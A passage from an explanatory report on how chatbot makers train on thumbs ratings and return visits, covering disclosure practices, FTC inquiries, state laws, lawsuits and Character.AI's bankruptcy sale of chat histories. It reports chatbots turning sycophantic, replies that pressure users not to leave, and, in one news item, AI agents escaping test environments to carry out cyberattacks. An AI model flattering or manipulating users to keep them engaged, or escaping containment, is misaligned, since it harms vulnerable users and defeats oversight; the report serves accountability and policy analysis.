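OpenAI and Anthropic also publish long descriptions of how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and adherence to it is one factor in the rewards OpenAI uses in training. But the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released its most sycophantic update. Outsiders can use such a document as a standard for judging a model, but they can't learn from it whether the rewards push the model toward that standard or away from it.

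Anthropic wrote in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 that it wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging. This too is a goal, and return visits alone couldn't show whether Claude meets it.

System cards, the reports that accompany major models, come closer to describing results. GPT-5's card reports reduced sycophancy, but readers can't tell how much of the reduction came from using thumbs ratings differently. OpenAI said it publishes these cards for big launches, and it had treated the April 2025 update as a minor one. King and colleagues note that system cards are optional and follow no common standard.

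### Where each company stands

The table includes research papers and company posts as well as privacy terms.

| Developer | Collection and training | Role | Weight | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Disclosed | Thumbs as a reward; ratings and usage in A/B tests | No | Tentative account of one failure |
| Anthropic | Disclosed | Feedback may train models, role unstated | No | No |
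| Google | Disclosed | Feedback may train models, role unstated | No | No |
| Meta | Disclosed | Named in papers | Given for the heart experiment | Measured in papers |
| Microsoft (2025) | Disclosed for chats | No | No | No |
| xAI | Unclear which usage data it trains on | No | No | No |
| Character.AI | Trains on "user feedback" | Signals not named | No | No |
| Replika | Users can see the voting buttons | No detailed account for current models | No | No |
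| Chai | Disclosed in a 2023 paper | Named in that paper | Current mix not public | Effect on engagement only |

Meta has disclosed the most, almost entirely through its researchers. Han and colleagues reported how much weight they gave heart reactions in training, and that the chatbot then said goodbye more often. Meta's privacy policy includes neither detail. Nie and colleagues also disclosed the signals they tried, while calling the development of conversational AI "largely opaque".

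Companies publish these papers late, though, and choose what to disclose. The paper on Meta's characters is dated March 2026, so people who chatted with the version released in October 2024 had to wait about 17 months to learn how Meta had trained it. They still don't know whether Meta's current models use the same method.

Chai's paper measures engagement but not how the chatbot's replies changed, so it only partly shows the effect of using conversations and feedback.

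Sharma and colleagues analyzed thumbs ratings from real conversations with Claude. These ratings show what some users rate highly, but outsiders don't know whether Anthropic used them in training.

### Are there good reasons for silence?

Companies can reasonably keep some details private because of competition. A rival could save months of work if it knew exactly how a company filters ratings and how it trains and combines its reward models. But Meta published much of this for its characters, including which methods failed, and Chai released its training data. Confirming that return visits help decide what to release would help a competitor far less, since competitors presumably already know they could use return visits this way.

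The risk of gaming depends on how much a company reveals and when. If people knew the exact threshold at which ratings affect training, organized groups could flood a chatbot with thumbs-ups for replies that favor their cause. They can already try this, however, since the purpose of the thumbs buttons is fairly obvious. Meta faces a similar risk from people who want more reach for their posts, but it still promised more openness about its ranking systems in *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023). Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* outlines how signals help order posts. A company could also publish the details only after retiring a model, when there would be little left to game.

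Privacy is a strong reason for developers not to publish conversations, but it doesn't justify withholding the role, weight or effect of a signal. Removing names may not be enough to protect users, because people describe their jobs, families and illnesses in ways that can identify them. King and colleagues cite a case in which reporters identified at least one person from Meta chat data. But a developer could report, for example, that thumbs ratings made a model 5% more likely to agree with users without revealing anything about any of them.

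OpenAI said it didn't announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. It admitted that its release notes had included too little information, and promised to communicate about even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Those limitations could include the effects of user signals, but OpenAI didn't commit to reporting which signals it used.

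Companies may also stay quiet because disclosure attracts criticism. Much of the public evidence that user signals can make chatbots worse comes from OpenAI's account of its sycophantic update and Meta's account of its goodbyes. A company that trained its chatbots in a similar way but published nothing would look better than either company.

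## What have regulators and courts asked about engagement?

Companies can decline to tell the public how they use ratings and return visits, but some regulators can order them to answer. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent such orders to seven companies with chatbots that can act as companions. Tech Policy Press' *FTC Opens Inquiry into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* lists Alphabet, Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), Instagram, Meta Platforms, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. The list does not include Luka, which makes Replika, or Chai, which has published more than most companies about training on whether users keep talking.

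The FTC opened its inquiry under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without pursuing a specific case. According to DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025), one commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, had already called for a study of how companion bots affect children's mental health. The FTC presented the inquiry mainly as protection for children and teenagers, but many of its questions cover users of every age.

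### What the FTC wanted to know

The first subject listed in the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* is how companies "monetize user engagement". Each company had 45 days to reply, and an official had to swear to the answers. These are the main requests about engagement:

| Subject | What the company had to provide |
|---|---|
| Money | Every way it earns or plans to earn from the chatbot, and any link it has drawn between revenue and measured engagement |
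| Plans | How it meant to gain users or make chat sessions longer or more frequent, including presentations to investors |
| Features | Designs and practices that had this effect, or were likely to |
| Usage | Monthly figures for active users, sessions per day, and minutes per session, day and month |
| Characters | The 100 most popular each year, ranked by number of users and by how often and how long people chatted |
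| Research | Studies of how the chatbot affects engagement or harms users |
| Minors | Usage patterns, including the time of day |

The FTC asked for the median and the 75th and 95th percentiles of sessions and minutes instead of an average. Suppose 90 of an app's 100 users chat for 20 minutes a day and the other ten for five hours. The average is 48 minutes, which matches neither group. The median is 20 minutes and the 95th percentile is five hours, which shows how long the heavy users chat. Chai's researchers, by contrast, excluded conversations of more than 100 messages from their main measure.

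The definitions are broad too. A "negative impact" can come from excessive use as well as from what the chatbot writes. The chatbot's output includes messages sent outside the app to bring someone back, such as a notification in which the companion sounds jealous. A companion product is any generative AI service that can simulate human-like communication, for example by giving advice or emotional support. That definition would cover ChatGPT and Meta AI.

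The FTC asked how each company trained and fine-tuned its models, which a company might answer with a general sentence about user feedback. It did not directly ask which user signals serve as training rewards or how much weight they have.

The request for research is more likely to reveal a selection signal. The FTC counts A/B tests as research, and it asked for the findings of any research on how often or how long people chat, along with any recommendations based on those findings. The request seems to cover OpenAI's test of HH, the sycophantic model that users were more likely to come back to daily. It also seems to cover Meta's seven-day tests of its characters, if Meta measured sessions or messages. A full answer could show what a company knew about a model's effect on return visits when it chose to release the model.

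The public may see little of this, because the FTC promised to report confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymous form. Such studies can also take years. The agency began a similar study of social media and video streaming companies in December 2020 and released its staff report in September 2024.

### A separate investigation

In September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the agency opened the investigation in the summer, amid concern about AI agents that escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks.

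In this investigation, unlike in the companion study, the FTC is looking for possible violations of the law. OpenAI is involved in both. Deutscher (2026), in *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks*, writes that the agency plans to examine whether the companies engaged in unfair or deceptive practices, and will probably look at harm from rogue agents. The agency was reportedly drafting civil investigative demands, which are formal requests for information about a possible violation.

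Neither report mentions engagement, sycophancy or training on user signals. The law on deceptive practices could apply to some of these subjects, for instance if a company said it didn't optimize for time spent and its records showed that it did. But nothing reported so far suggests the FTC is pursuing that question here.

Forty-two state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records on both sycophancy and user retention, which might let the states connect the two. The FTC asked about engagement in detail in its study of companion chatbots but never mentioned sycophancy by name.

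In Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), four former technologists from the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Justice Department listed questions about OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. They asked who approved it, how it scored on internal safety metrics and what score it needed for release. They had no power to compel an answer. They didn't ask about return visits, and journalists reported only later that year that return visits had played a part in the release decision.

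### Rules on notices, design and training

Lawmakers have mostly required companies to disclose information to users. The table compares four sets of rules that apply, or would apply, to companion chatbots.

| Rules | Notices | Design and behavior | Training and metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243, as signed in October 2025 | Users must learn that the chatbot is an AI if they could be misled; known minors get a reminder to take a break at least every three hours | Procedures for suicidal users; limits on sexual content for known minors | No limits |
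| New York's companion law, in force since November 2025 | A reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human | Procedures for suicidal users | No limits |
| EU AI Act | Users must learn that they are talking to an AI | A ban on manipulative techniques likely to cause significant harm | No specific limits on engagement rewards |
| China's draft rules of December 2025 | A reminder after two hours of continuous use | No obstructing users who want to leave; no designing for dependence | Separate consent before training on conversations |

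A reminder every three hours would miss most of the use that earlier sections describe. Character.AI's former chief executive said its users spent an average of 75 minutes a day on the app, according to *一家AI明星公司申请破产* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Someone who chats for 75 minutes every evening could become very attached without seeing a reminder to take a break. The reminders also don't affect what the chatbot learns, so a company could comply with the California and New York laws while training its model to maximize return visits.

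An earlier version of California's SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from encouraging more use or giving users rewards, such as an unexpected intimate scene, at unpredictable intervals. (These are different from the rewards used in training.) Legislators removed the clause before passing the bill.

Mills (2026) points out in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that SB 243 lets people sue, so enforcement doesn't depend on a regulator. Mills also reports that a newer California bill, SB 300, cleared a committee in August 2026 with measures against manipulative engagement techniques and emotional dependence. A third state law, Connecticut's SB 5, is mainly about protecting minors, according to Mills.

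The EU's ban on manipulation could apply to a tactic that a chatbot learned from user signals, because it covers techniques that distort people's behavior whether or not the distortion is intended. But the ban describes the techniques as purposefully manipulative or deceptive, so a company could argue that a tactic its model learned by accident doesn't count. The ban also requires significant harm. In the farewell experiment, the most effective manipulative reply kept people for about 82 extra seconds, and a regulator would struggle to call that significant harm. Months of such replies to someone who is already dependent would make a stronger case.

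China's draft comes closest of the four to regulating the signals themselves. It would forbid providers from designing chatbots with the goal of making users dependent or replacing their social lives. A message like "Please don't leave, I need you!" would be hard to defend under a rule against obstructing users who want to leave. But the draft doesn't mention retention. A company that chose between two models by day-30 retention could say its goal was a useful product, and a regulator would need the company's test records to show otherwise.

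The consent requirement restricts which conversations a company may train on, but a user who agrees still doesn't learn which behavior the training rewards. The requirement could also bias the data if the people most attached to a companion chatbot are the most willing to share their chats with its maker.

### Allegations against Replika, Character.AI and OpenAI

Three organizations asked the FTC in January 2025 to act against Luka over its chatbot Replika. According to Mills, they alleged in a 67-page complaint that Luka used deceptive marketing, including faked testimonials, and manipulative attempts to sell upgrades to vulnerable users. Anyone can file such a complaint, and filing one doesn't mean the FTC agrees with it.

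Four months later, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka €5 million. It found that the company had not checked users' ages adequately, lacked a sufficient legal basis for processing emotional data, and had not been open enough about how it used data. None of these findings concerns engagement. But the finding on legal basis could affect training more than a required notice would, because a company that cannot legally process a conversation cannot legally train a model on it either, whichever signal is attached to it. The authority also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained Replika's model.

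The best-known suit against Character.AI came from Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024. According to *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026), her complaint alleged that the company used an emotionally manipulative chatbot to draw him into a sexually exploitative relationship, and that it reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Character.AI settled this and several other suits in 2026, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. A trial might also have required the company to explain how it measured engagement and whether those measures shaped its models.

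Jones reports that Kentucky's attorney general accuses Character.AI of using minors' personal and emotional disclosures to improve its model while concealing this, and of failing to get parents' consent for children under 13. The company acknowledges in its training documentation that it trains on users' interactions. That acknowledgment confirms part of the practice, but it doesn't show that the company concealed it or whether the company rewarded its models for getting such disclosures.

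OpenAI has faced similar suits. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's plans and that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependence. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death. Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, spoke with Sam Altman about the case and came away "encouraged" by the company's actions.

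A claim that a company designed its chatbot to create dependence needs evidence about the company's decisions. Internal test results might provide that evidence, but a harmful conversation alone doesn't. The claim would be much stronger if staff had seen that one version kept vulnerable people talking longer and released it for that reason. If staff had never made such a comparison, parents suing the company would have to rely more on what it should have foreseen.

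### Long sessions, little revenue

Character.AI's bankruptcy has produced firmer figures about its business than the settled lawsuits did. The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it was then losing $8 million a month and that computing made up 45% of its costs. Monthly advertising revenue had grown from $0.5 million to $2.5 million in 13 months.

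The former chief executive's figures help explain the losses, though they come from his public statements, not court filings. Besides the 75 minutes a day, he reported over 20 million monthly users and annual revenue of a little more than $30 million, or about $1.50 per user. Even if the typical user opened the app on only five days a month, they would have spent 75 hours a year on it, and the company would have earned about two cents an hour.

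Long sessions can be a poor guide to what a chatbot earns. Character.AI had plenty of engagement but couldn't cover the cost of it. A new owner would inherit its fast-growing ad business and a reason to keep users viewing ads.

### Who gets the conversations?

The planned sale of Character.AI includes its users' chat histories. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) reproduces a court notice that the company wants to sell or license all or most of its assets. The company's later statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), says that user information, including chat histories, will move to the buyer along with the app. The court has not yet approved the sale but has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8, 2026. The company expects to complete the sale around the end of that month.

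The buyer would be Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed in Delaware the day before Character.AI picked it as the opening bidder. The judge let it open the auction only on the condition that Character.AI say who was behind it. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that it was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports 21 million accounts, so the cash price, which also covers the brand and the AI models, would be a little over a dollar per account. The company values the whole bid at over $32 million. Disney would separately pay $20 million, partly for a license to some of the technology.

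Character.AI objects to calling this a sale of data. It says the buyer will keep the app running and needs the chat histories so that people can continue their conversations. That is a fair point, since many users would be upset if a companion lost two years of their conversations. But the same records would also be useful for training, and a buyer could want them for both reasons.

The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the original terms of the sale, as Giella reports for Newsweek in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), those terms would not have required the buyer to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honor requests to delete data. The buyer could also have resold the data. Each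 chat is linked to the user's profile and IP address, and to a risk score if the company had flagged the user. Some of the chats are with characters that posed as therapists or doctors.

The dispute over consent is partly about what Character.AI promised users. Its privacy policy said, "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". But the company argues that the policy already permits a transfer like this one, according to the news digest *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Rijo (2026) writes in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the draft contract depended on a court order moving the chats without users' further consent. In November the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, appointed a privacy ombudsman to advise the court on such questions.

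Under the terms announced on December 2, accounts of users under 18 and their data will not be transferred. The states may have won this concession, or the company may have decided on it alone. The states had counted more than 2.1 million accounts registered to minors. However, if teenagers gave a false age when signing up, their accounts and conversations might still be transferred with those of adults.

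Leaving out those accounts also doesn't remove what the models learned from them. Jones points out that traces of a deleted conversation remain in a model trained on it, and people can sometimes recover personal details from them. The attorneys general asked the judge to exclude certain sensitive data and the models trained on it. They cited cases in which the FTC made companies destroy models. In 2022, for example, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy any algorithms it had built with data its Kurbo program collected from children under 13.

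That remedy would be drastic for Character.AI, because an app without its models may not be worth $24.7 million. It would also be hard to apply precisely if minors' chats are mixed into the training data of every model. The company may have records that show whether they are. According to the states' filings, it told its proposed buyer that it had tracked the source of the transferred training data for each model and which consents applied.

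The case shows that a company's promise to chatbot users about their conversation data may last only as long as the company does. Someone might have told a character about an eating disorder in 2024 under one company's policy, and a different company could hold that chat in 2027. Smirks and Pangs says it will maintain Character.AI's standards for safety and privacy, but it has not said publicly which user signals it would train on. A new owner could use old conversations to train models for a goal the previous owner never had.
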